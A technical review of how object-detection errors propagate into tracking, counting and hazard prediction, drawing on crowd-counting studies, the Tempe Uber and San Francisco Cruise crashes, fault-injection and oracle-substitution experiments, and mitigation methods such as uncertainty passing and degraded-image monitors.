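By this calculation, a detector that misses 30% of frames is almost harmless. Salvi and colleagues found that a YOLOv5 model missed an object in the area ahead in about 23% of driving images, even in conditions they considered suitable for the model. If the misses were independent, the chance of nine in a row would be about two in a million. Salvi and colleagues are much more cautious in their safety calculation, where they count every missed stopped car as a crash.

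Treating misses in successive frames as independent is a poor assumption in darkness or behind an obstacle, because the cause of a miss lasts much longer than a frame. The light level and the colour of a person's coat stay the same from one frame to the next, even though sensor noise changes. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about three seconds to pass behind a parked car 4.5 metres long, which is 96 frames at 30 frames per second. Flashing emergency lights can also lower a detector's scores for several frames at a time.

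Suppose the detector still misses 30% of frames overall, but the chance of a miss is 90% right after another miss and about 4% right after a detection. The chance of missing nine given consecutive frames is then 0.3 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.13, over 6,000 times higher than with independent misses. Two detectors with the same recall can therefore cause a tracker to lose objects at very different rates.

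A tracker can bridge longer gaps if it keeps unmatched tracks for longer. But its predictions get worse with time, and it becomes more likely to give the old track's number to a different person.

### Counting people in crowds

*GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) measured how occlusion affects a count of people in the entrance tunnels of a football stadium. The system matched 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden. The stadium annotations did not follow individuals from frame to frame, so the researchers could not check whether each report belonged to the right person.

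He and colleagues therefore used MOT20, a public collection of crowd videos. Its annotations give each pedestrian an identity that persists across frames, along with a full-body box and a visibility value in each frame. They placed six virtual gates in each of four videos and used the annotated boxes to list every crossing. A crossing reported by a system counts as correct if it has the right person and direction and is within one second and one body height of the listed crossing. They averaged each person's visibility over the two seconds around the crossing and called it "low" if less than 25% of the person was visible and "high" if at least 75% was.

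The researchers ran three trackers, ByteTrack, OC-SORT and BoT-SORT, on the same boxes from a YOLOX detector that had not been trained on MOT20. They also built a tuned system that accepts lower-scoring boxes and joins broken tracks. They ran it once with YOLOX's boxes and once with the annotated ones. They developed their analysis on two of the videos and used the other two to confirm the findings. The table gives the number of crossings recovered.

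| System | Low visibility, development (of 180) | High, development (of 210) | Low, confirmation (of 427) | High, confirmation (of 1,217) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 83 | 206 | 140 | 1,158 |
| OC-SORT | 70 | 206 | 79 | 1,128 |
| BoT-SORT | 84 | 208 | 136 | 1,158 |
| Tuned system, YOLOX boxes | 99 | 205 | 184 | 1,176 |
| Tuned system, annotated boxes | 173 | 209 | 412 | 1,211 |

On the development videos, the three trackers recovered 39 to 47% of low-visibility crossings and 98 to 99% of high-visibility ones. Before the confirmation run, He and colleagues decided that the pattern would count as confirmed only if, in each video, every tracker recovered at most 70% of low-visibility crossings and at least 90% of high-visibility ones. All three trackers met both criteria in both videos, and they recovered fewer low-visibility crossings than on the development videos, at 19 to 33% overall.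 The test was not completely blind, because the researchers had already seen some baseline results for these videos.

The total count hides much of this loss. On the development videos, ByteTrack reported 644 crossings when there were 724, a shortfall of 11%. But only 580 of its reports were correct, so it missed 20% of the crossings. The other 64 reports matched no real crossing, but they offset some of the misses in the total.

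The last two rows of the table use the same tracker and counting rules and differ only in the boxes. The tuned system missed 81 of the 180 low-visibility crossings on the development videos with the detector's boxes, but only 7 with the annotated boxes. The tracker and counting rules can therefore handle nearly all of these crossings when the boxes are good.

However, a better detector probably could not recover all 74 of the others. The annotated boxes include parts of the body that are hidden in the image, so a detector would have to guess where they are. The reference crossings come from the same annotated boxes, which gives the system an advantage in timing and position. Because the substitution both supplies missing boxes and corrects misplaced ones, it doesn't show which error did more harm.

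He and colleagues also tested whether reconnecting broken tracks would be enough. They used the annotated identities to rejoin fragments across gaps of up to two seconds, more reliably than a real system could. ByteTrack gained only 6 low-visibility crossings, BoT-SORT 9 and OC-SORT 21. When they let BoT-SORT compare people's appearance as well as their positions, its count fell from 84 to 81.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted half of each person's annotated boxes before running the tracker, either in scattered frames or in consecutive ones. The system still recovered about 90% of all crossings when the deletions were scattered, but only 22% when they were consecutive. Part of the difference comes from the counter, which discards its record of which side of the gate a person was on after a gap of more than half a second, or 13 missing frames in a row at 25 frames per second.

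### Where the missing crossings disappear

The counter first looks for a possible crossing, in which a track passes from the region on one side of the gate to the region on the other. It then counts the crossing only if the track goes far enough into the second region (the depth check) and spends enough time on the correct side before and after. Repeated crossings close together count as one.

For every missed crossing, He and colleagues looked for the step at which it was lost. The table shows low-visibility misses for ByteTrack and BASE, a stronger system that its developers had tuned on MOT20. BASE uses later frames to improve earlier parts of a track, so its results show what is possible with recorded video, not live video. It recovered 63% of the low-visibility crossings in the development videos and 78% in the others.

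| What happened to the crossing | ByteTrack, development | ByteTrack, confirmation | BASE, development | BASE, confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nearby box linked to the person | 19 | 117 | 20 | 26 |
| Linked boxes, but no possible crossing | 30 | 52 | 23 | 28 |
| Failed the depth check | 11 | 34 | 13 | 25 |
| Not accepted as the right person | 20 | 54 | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong direction, time or position | 9 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
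| Other | 8 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total missed | 97 | 287 | 66 | 92 |

BASE's published files don't specify where their coordinates start. The table uses one of the two possible starting points, and using the other would change the figures by at most two.

For OC-SORT and BoT-SORT, the first two rows account for 47 to 79% of the low-visibility misses. The first row includes missed detections, but also boxes that the analysis failed to link to a person because they were badly placed or fit two people almost equally well. In the second row, the tracker followed the person but not across the gate. For example, all 72 boxes in one BASE track were in the region the person had walked into. This can happen when a track starts late or when the lower edges of its boxes are in the wrong place.

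Relaxing the counter's checks can't help with either kind of loss. When He and colleagues removed all the checks, BASE's low-visibility count on the development videos rose from 114 to 127 of 180, but its precision, the share of its reports that matched a listed crossing, fell from about 96% to 77%. ByteTrack's count rose from 83 to 95, and its precision fell from 90% to 66%.

This loss of precision depends partly on how a crossing is defined. The list of reference crossings leaves out people who barely entered the second region, and many of the extra reports match these short crossings. If the list includes them, precision without the checks is about 94% for BASE and 79% for ByteTrack. Whether a counter should register someone who steps over the line and turns back depends on what the count is for.

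The reference crossings are less certain when a person is mostly hidden. Two of the study's authors checked a sample of 88 against the video. Before discussing their answers, both confirmed the person, crossing and direction in all 18 high-visibility cases but only 18 of the 34 low-visibility ones. ByteTrack missed 8 of the 18 confirmed low-visibility crossings and none of the high-visibility ones. It therefore probably does miss more crossings when people are mostly hidden, although the sample is small and doubtful references may exaggerate the difference.

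In the stadium videos, a system that took its boxes from CrowdDet, a more sensitive detector designed for crowds, matched 101 of the 138 crossings by mostly hidden people, while the YOLOX system matched 40. But the CrowdDet system made 296 reports in that group, and only about a third were correct. Switching from YOLOX to CrowdDet therefore changed the total from a serious undercount to an even larger overcount.

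### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. It continued to detect her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

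| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
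| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, but whenever the class changed, it ignored the past positions and usually treated the object as stationary. If the object stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle a little longer, the software predicted that it would travel along its lane. Neither prediction had the pedestrian walking into the car's path. At 1.4 metres per second, a person needs about three seconds to cross a lane as wide as those in Tempe, so even a short history of her positions would probably have shown that she was moving sideways.

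The NTSB blames more than this perception failure. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although its operators had occasionally encountered them. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, but it delayed braking for one second because Uber wanted to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard after that delay if braking could no longer prevent the collision, even though hard braking would have reduced the speed of impact. During self-driving tests, Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

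The NTSB concluded that the main cause was the operator's failure to monitor the car. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and oversight of its operators, the state's oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there.

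The listed causes do not include darkness. NTSB investigators judged the street lighting sufficient, and the classifications in the table came from radar and lidar (laser scanning), neither of which needs outside light. The crash is therefore evidence that an unstable classification can make a prediction worse, but it doesn't show how cameras perform at night.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. In a simulation with the recorded sensor data, a newer version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other improvements, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping past positions contributed.

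### The San Francisco crash

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped briefly, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

According to Exponent, the car had tracked the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan struck her, but its tracking became intermittent within the next second. The system last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. The car began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact, because the system had detected something ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

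A second perception error made her injuries worse. The software chose its response to a collision based on where its latest tracks placed the struck object. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car rather than in front of it. It responded to side impacts by pulling over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, until it detected abnormal wheel movement and stopped.

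Exponent attributed this response to the pedestrian's wrong position and not to the unstable class, because the software treats any struck object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. In Tempe, by contrast, each change of class erased the history needed to predict a path. A map error also contributed in San Francisco. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software looked for another place to stop.

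*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) puts more emphasis on the design. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. After hitting the pedestrian itself, the robotaxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that has just lost track of a nearby pedestrian should assume the person is still close and wait for remote approval before it moves.

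Exponent and Koopman also disagree on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent says in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Koopman cites another part of the same analysis, which found that the car would not have hit the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Stopping from 18.4 mph in that distance requires a deceleration of about 0.5 g, or 0.7 g if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. Good brakes on a dry road can do this, so Koopman's reading seems right for a computer that reacts at once. A human driver would probably have hit her, but Exponent agrees that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards.

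The car had no safety driver, and Koopman thinks one could have prevented the dragging. Exponent did not review Cruise's wider safety systems or culture, so its analysis can't show how much these contributed. Neither Koopman nor Exponent names darkness as a cause, although the crash happened at about 9:30 p.m.

Cruise recalled the software on November 7, 2023. According to NHTSA's summary, the defect was that the collision detection system could make the car pull over when it should have stayed in place.

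## Measuring and limiting the spread of errors

When a car brakes too late, the fault may lie in its detector, its tracker or both. Developers can investigate with two kinds of experiment. In fault injection, they put known errors into one module and record what the next module does. In oracle substitution, they replace one module's output with the correct answer and record how much of the final error disappears.

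### What each experiment can show

Injecting errors into a detector's output can measure how often the whole system fails when the detector is wrong, which is one term of the failure formula for two-stage systems. If a developer deletes a random tenth of the detector's boxes, changes nothing else, and the tracker then loses twice as many pedestrians, the deletions caused the extra losses. Injection can't measure how often the detector is wrong in normal use, and its results depend on how closely the injected errors resemble real ones. For example, a tracker handles scattered misses much better than the same number in a row.

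Oracle substitution uses the errors the system really makes, so the developer doesn't have to guess what they look like. But it shows what a perfect module would achieve, and a real one may never come close. For example, the annotated boxes that recovered most of GateTrace's missed crossings included parts of people that were hidden from the camera.

The gains from correcting each module separately don't sum to the gain from correcting them together. Suppose a number-plate system fails on 25 cars out of 100. In 10 cases only the detector is wrong, in 10 only the character recogniser is wrong, and in 5 both are. Perfect boxes would fix 10 failures and a perfect recogniser would fix another 10, but correcting both would fix all 25.

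### A model of how detection errors spread

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, used fault injection to study how detection errors affect object localisation, which means working out where other objects are on the road, not where the vehicle itself is. Existing public data covered either single modules or whole vehicles, so researchers could not use it to link an error in one module to an error in the next.

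The study uses a physics-based driving simulator. One detector finds objects in camera images (2-D detection), another finds them in lidar scans (3-D detection), and a localisation module combines the results. The modules exchange messages through the Robot Operating System, a common software framework. The researchers' program intercepts and corrupts some of these messages, for example by adding noise to an image or deleting lidar points. The table gives the probability of injecting an error. The researchers based this probability on published tests of detectors in bad weather.

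| Simulated weather | 2-D detection | 3-D detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% |
| Snow | 40% | 25% |
| Rain | 55% | 50% |
| Fog | 60% | 60% |

Each run lasted 200 seconds, with 20 records per second. In four scenarios, one for each kind of weather, these probabilities applied throughout. Three more scenarios had snow, rain or fog only from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200 seconds. The team ran each scenario 30 times.

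Their statistical model gives the localisation module an error rate that changes over time:

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tⱼ)).

Here λ₀ is the rate of errors that the module makes on its own, and the sum covers all earlier detection errors, at times tⱼ. Each detection error immediately raises the localisation error rate by α. The increase then fades at a rate set by β, as new sensor data replace the old. Over time, one detection error causes α/β localisation errors on average. Each of the two detectors has its own α and β.

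The researchers first tested the model on artificial data with known answers. Two detectors each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and each error caused 0.3 localisation errors on average. The localisation module made another 0.5 errors per unit of time on its own. Its total rate was therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and about a fifth of its errors came from the detectors. The fitted model gave 0.48 for the module's own rate and just under 0.30 for the errors caused by each detection error, both close to the true values.

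The model can't identify the cause of any single error with certainty. In the artificial data, a detection error at first raises the localisation error rate by 0.09. If there were no other recent detection errors, a localisation error immediately afterwards has only a 15% chance (0.09/0.59) of having come from the detector.

Pan and colleagues fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each simulated drive and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20 seconds. The model had the lowest average prediction error in all seven scenarios. Simpler models that ignore error propagation did about as well in constant weather but much worse in intermittent weather.

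Part of this advantage may come from the timing of the test. In the intermittent scenarios, the last 20 seconds fall entirely within a period of bad weather, but only 80 of the first 180 seconds do. A model with a constant error rate would therefore predict too few errors, even if none spread between modules. A simple model given the start times of the bad weather would be harder to beat.

The model also assumes that the camera and lidar detectors fail independently in any given weather. Occlusion often violates this assumption, because a van can hide a pedestrian from both sensors.

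A dataset from the team's earlier work is part of DR-AIR, a free online repository for research on AI reliability. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) introduced the repository. The dataset covers the same seven kinds of weather and records the injection settings and the errors of all three modules over time. Its runs last 20 seconds instead of 200, so it doesn't contain the 2026 runs.

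### Replacing true boxes with detected ones

*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (Fu and Chen, 2026) measures how much detection errors harm a module that predicts danger. The module uses three successive camera images and the object boxes in them to predict at which of the next eight time steps each object will be dangerous. The scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies exact boxes, so the researchers could compare the module's results using true boxes with its results using detected ones.

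Coverage is the share of dangerous objects for which the predicted period includes the entire real period. The table shows how coverage changed when detected boxes replaced the true ones.

| Method | One hazard | Several hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | −0.102 | −0.171 |
| Bayesian network | −0.078 | −0.134 |
| Kalman filter | −0.159 | −0.237 |
| Fu and Chen's method | −0.071 | −0.104 |

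All the methods lost more coverage when a scene contained several hazards. Their predicted danger periods also grew longer, which should have raised coverage, so the module must have predicted the wrong times or missed some dangerous objects.

The comparison doesn't separate missed detections from box errors. A third run could separate them by using true boxes only for the objects the detector found. The difference between this run and the one with detected boxes would show the effect of box errors, and the remaining loss would come mainly from missed objects.

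### Reliable distance

A detector's average score is a poor guide to how far ahead a car can rely on it. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this distance on a test road in Virginia. They photographed a red car and a dummy pedestrian from 4 to 250 metres away, in clear daylight and in artificial rain by day and night.

For each image, the researchers multiply the box's IoU by its confidence score. They then estimate how this product's average and spread change with distance. The reliable distance is the farthest at which the product has a chosen chance of exceeding a chosen limit, such as a 50% chance of exceeding 0.5. To compare detectors, they average this distance over many combinations of chance and limit. The table gives the results for the car on a rainy night without streetlights.

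| Detector | Average precision at IoU 0.5 | Average reliable distance |
|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 0.288 | 37.3 m |
| Grounding DINO | 0.297 | 29.6 m |
| YOLOX | 0.212 | 23.8 m |
| DyHead | 0.362 | 21.5 m |
| Deformable DETR | 0.133 | 3.8 m |

DyHead had the highest average precision but the second-shortest reliable distance. Average precision combines all distances and uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes. DyHead's combined scores were lower than GLIP's and varied more from image to image, so a system with a fixed confidence threshold might repeatedly lose the car. In 11 of the 16 experiments, however, models with a long reliable distance also did well on the standard scores.

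The reliable distance also depends on the type of object. In clear daylight, it averaged 107 metres for the car and 24 metres for the dummy pedestrian with Mask2Former, a model that outlines objects.

The measure has two weaknesses. Confidence scores mean different things in different detectors, so multiplying by them favours detectors that give high scores. The formula also uses the farthest distance at which a detector passes, even if it fails at shorter distances. The detectors that Vassilev and colleagues tested on a partly hidden stop sign failed this way at about 10 metres.

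A planner needs the reliable distance to exceed the car's stopping distance. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 0.5 g, which is plausible on wet asphalt, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 50 metres from 40 mph. In the table, only GLIP's average exceeds 32 metres, and no model's average exceeds 50 metres. Looser settings would extend the reliable distance, but the planner would have to accept less certain or less accurate boxes.

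### Wider crops

If a second model works only inside the detected box, adding a margin around the box can keep the whole object in view when the box is slightly off. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, uses such a margin when identifying British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. MegaDetector finds the animals, and a second model classifies the species. The software extends each box in all four directions by 20% of its longer side, then expands it to a square.

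For a person's box 60 pixels wide and 180 pixels high, this adds 36 pixels on each side and then widens the crop to 252 by 252 pixels. The whole person stays inside the crop even if the box is off by up to 36 pixels vertically or 96 pixels horizontally.

However, the crop has nearly six times the area of the original box. If a second person of the same size stands beside the first, 36 pixels away, the crop fully contains both people. The first person also fills only 71% of the crop's height, so fine details become smaller when the software resizes the crop for the second model. A wide margin therefore works better for a lone animal than for a pedestrian in a crowd.

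### Training on the detector's own crops

When a second model is trained only on perfect crops, its training data lacks the cut-off or off-centre objects that a real detector will pass to it. Fergus therefore ran MegaDetector on the training images and matched its boxes to annotated animals at an IoU of at least 0.5. Each matched crop kept the annotated species name but used the detector's box. Of the 53,492 crops, 51,207 came from the detector. The rest showed animals without a matching detection, so Fergus cropped them using the annotated boxes.

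The second model had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.991 on separate test crops. The complete system named the right species, or correctly reported an empty image, in 88.8% of images from another wildlife project. Detection errors can explain only part of this gap, because the locations and scoring rules also differed. Neither figure isolates the benefit of training on the detector's crops. To measure that benefit directly, researchers could train one model on true crops and another on detected crops, then test both on the same detected crops.

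This training method makes the second model depend on a particular detector. If the developer replaces the detector, or if the cameras move to darker places, the boxes may no longer resemble those used in training.

It also doesn't automatically teach the second model to reject false alarms. Fergus discarded detections that matched no annotated animal, and all 28 classes are animals. If MegaDetector mistakes a branch for an animal, the second model will give the branch a species name. A "nothing" class trained on the discarded boxes could correct some of these mistakes.

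### Passing on uncertainty

A detector can also report how uncertain its boxes are, so that the next module can give doubtful ones less weight. Suppose a tracker predicts that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and a new box suggests 23 metres. If the two errors are independent, the best weight for the new measurement is

(tracker error)² / ((tracker error)² + (measurement error)²).

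If the measurement also has a typical error of 0.5 metres, its weight is one half and the combined estimate is 21.5 metres. If the typical error is 1.5 metres, the weight falls to one tenth and the estimate is 20.3 metres. The benefit depends on the detector reporting its uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident detector would still pull the estimate towards a bad box.

Fu and Chen use uncertainty at a later step, when software decides whether an object is dangerous. Their method, which uses conformal prediction, measures the errors in its danger scores on a separate set of scenes. If 90% of the errors were no larger than 0.3, for example, it would treat scores of at least 0.7 as dangerous, those of at most 0.3 as safe and those in between as undecided. The undecided range prevents the result from switching back and forth between safe and dangerous, as it could if a score stayed close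 to a single threshold.

In scenes with one hazard, coverage was 0.851 with this method and 0.667 with a fixed threshold, although this method's predicted danger periods were longer. Conformal prediction can guarantee a chosen level of coverage, but only if new scenes resemble those used to set the limits, so limits set by day may fail at night.

The researchers also used the danger predictions to trigger braking alerts for objects within 10 metres. They report the average number of alerts and the average number of errors, counting needless and missed alerts together. If both averages cover the same video frames, they are enough to calculate the two kinds of error separately. The table gives the results for scenes with one hazard, where the correct number of alerts was 16.2.

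| Alert rule | Alerts | Needless | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any object within 10 m | 43.3 | 28.3 | 1.2 |
| Within 10 m and predicted to be dangerous | 23.7 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Fu and Chen conclude that their method reduces needless braking without compromising safety. But by this calculation, the system missed about 27% of necessary alerts, up from about 7%. Some of those alerts may only have come a little late, but the trade-off needs a closer look before anyone uses the method in a car.

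### Flagging degraded images

If a detector misses an object completely, it outputs no box and therefore no uncertainty for that object. A run-time monitor can instead check whether the image is good enough for detection.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor from a detector's internal features. They trained a small additional network to give similar outputs for images with the same kind of damage, such as blur or noise, whatever the images show. The monitor flags any image whose output is too far from the average output for clean images. The detector doesn't need retraining.

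The researchers used AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, to measure how well the monitor separates clean COCO images from artificially degraded ones. With YOLOv10 features, the AUC was 0.886 for the mildest degradation and 0.971 for the most severe. A monitor based on another detector's confidence scores reached only 0.529 and 0.777.

Real weather was harder. On one set of road images, the AUC was 0.69 for heavy snow, 0.77 for dense fog and 0.79 for heavy rain. Adding artificial weather to the training images raised these figures to 0.72, 0.82 and 0.87.

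Even a good monitor can raise too many false alarms on video. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean images, it will raise 18 false alarms per minute on a camera that takes 30 images per second. The software could wait for several flagged images in a row, but it would then respond more slowly. Changing the camera may also require a new threshold for flagging images.

A flag does not mean the detector has missed something. Becker and colleagues point out that a detector may still work on a degraded image and may fail on a clean one. For example, when a pedestrian is behind a van on a clear day, image quality does not change, so the monitor is unlikely to raise a flag. The monitor is therefore more useful against bad light or weather than against occlusion. After a flag, the system could take another image, switch to a different model, slow down or rely more on a thermal camera.

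### Safe defaults

Sometimes the software has information that an object should be present even though the detector hasn't found it. If the map shows a traffic light ahead and the detector returns no box, the car can treat the light as red. Apollo effectively did this in the simulation with the largest position errors, where the car stopped when its search region contained no light.

A car that stops when it can't find an expected traffic light will stop needlessly whenever that light is green. Suppose a car passes 20 traffic lights a day, each is green half the time, and the detector fails to find 2% of them. The car will make one needless stop every five days on average. If it drove on instead, it would pass a red light just as often. A needless stop is usually much less dangerous, though the driver behind may not expect it. A car at 50 km/h can reduce this risk by starting to slow 100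 metres before the light, since it then needs to brake at only about 0.1 g.

Needless stops become a serious nuisance when bad conditions persist. If low sun raised the share of undetected lights to 50%, the same car would make five needless stops a day.

The default can't help if the light is missing from the map. It also fails if the detector finds the wrong light, as happened in the Apollo simulations with medium-sized position errors.

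Maps don't show pedestrians, so this kind of default can protect only pedestrians the system has already detected. Koopman's proposal after the San Francisco crash follows this logic, since it would keep a car where it is when the car loses track of a nearby pedestrian.

### One network or separate modules

All these remedies keep the modules separate. Developers can instead train one network to detect objects, track them and predict their paths.

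In *Li-ViP3D++*, Halinkovic, Masarykova and colleagues (2026) argue that separate modules pass on too little information. A detector may report a car's position and speed but leave out its brake lights and turn signals, which could help predict where the car will go. A single network can keep such details throughout.

Joint training also changes what the detection layers learn. A detector trained alone learns to produce accurate boxes, regardless of how its mistakes affect later modules. When the network is trained jointly, training also adjusts the detection layers to reduce errors in the predicted paths, so these layers can learn to avoid the mistakes that most harm prediction. Standard NMS obstructs this because it either keeps or deletes each box, and gradients can't pass through that decision.

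Halinkovic and colleagues' network combines camera and lidar data. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, it reached a detection mAP of 0.616 and scored 0.505 on a measure of detection and prediction together. Each update took 140 milliseconds, slightly less than the 146 milliseconds of the team's previous end-to-end network. These results show that joint training can work, but because both networks are end-to-end, the speed comparison doesn't show an advantage over separate modules.

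Tracking is still needed in a single end-to-end network. According to Halinkovic and colleagues, earlier end-to-end networks that predicted paths without explicit tracking did worse on partly hidden road users.

The main practical advantage of separate modules is that developers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. In Fergus's wildlife system, for example, MegaDetector found about 97% of the animals in a set of test images, compared with 84% for the detector Fergus had considered using instead. A later version kept MegaDetector and the same training crops but started from a newer species model. Its accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.6% after less than two hours of training on one graphics card. But identifying animals in photographs is much simpler than driving, and a new driving module may disrupt other modules that developers had tuned to work with the old one.

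Separate modules also make errors easier to trace. A developer can replace a detector's boxes with true ones because both have the same format and a clear meaning. Halinkovic and colleagues' network instead passes long lists of learned numbers between its tasks, and no annotator can supply the correct values for them. Developers can still check the boxes and paths it produces, but they can't use ordinary oracle substitution to measure how much of a path error began in detection.
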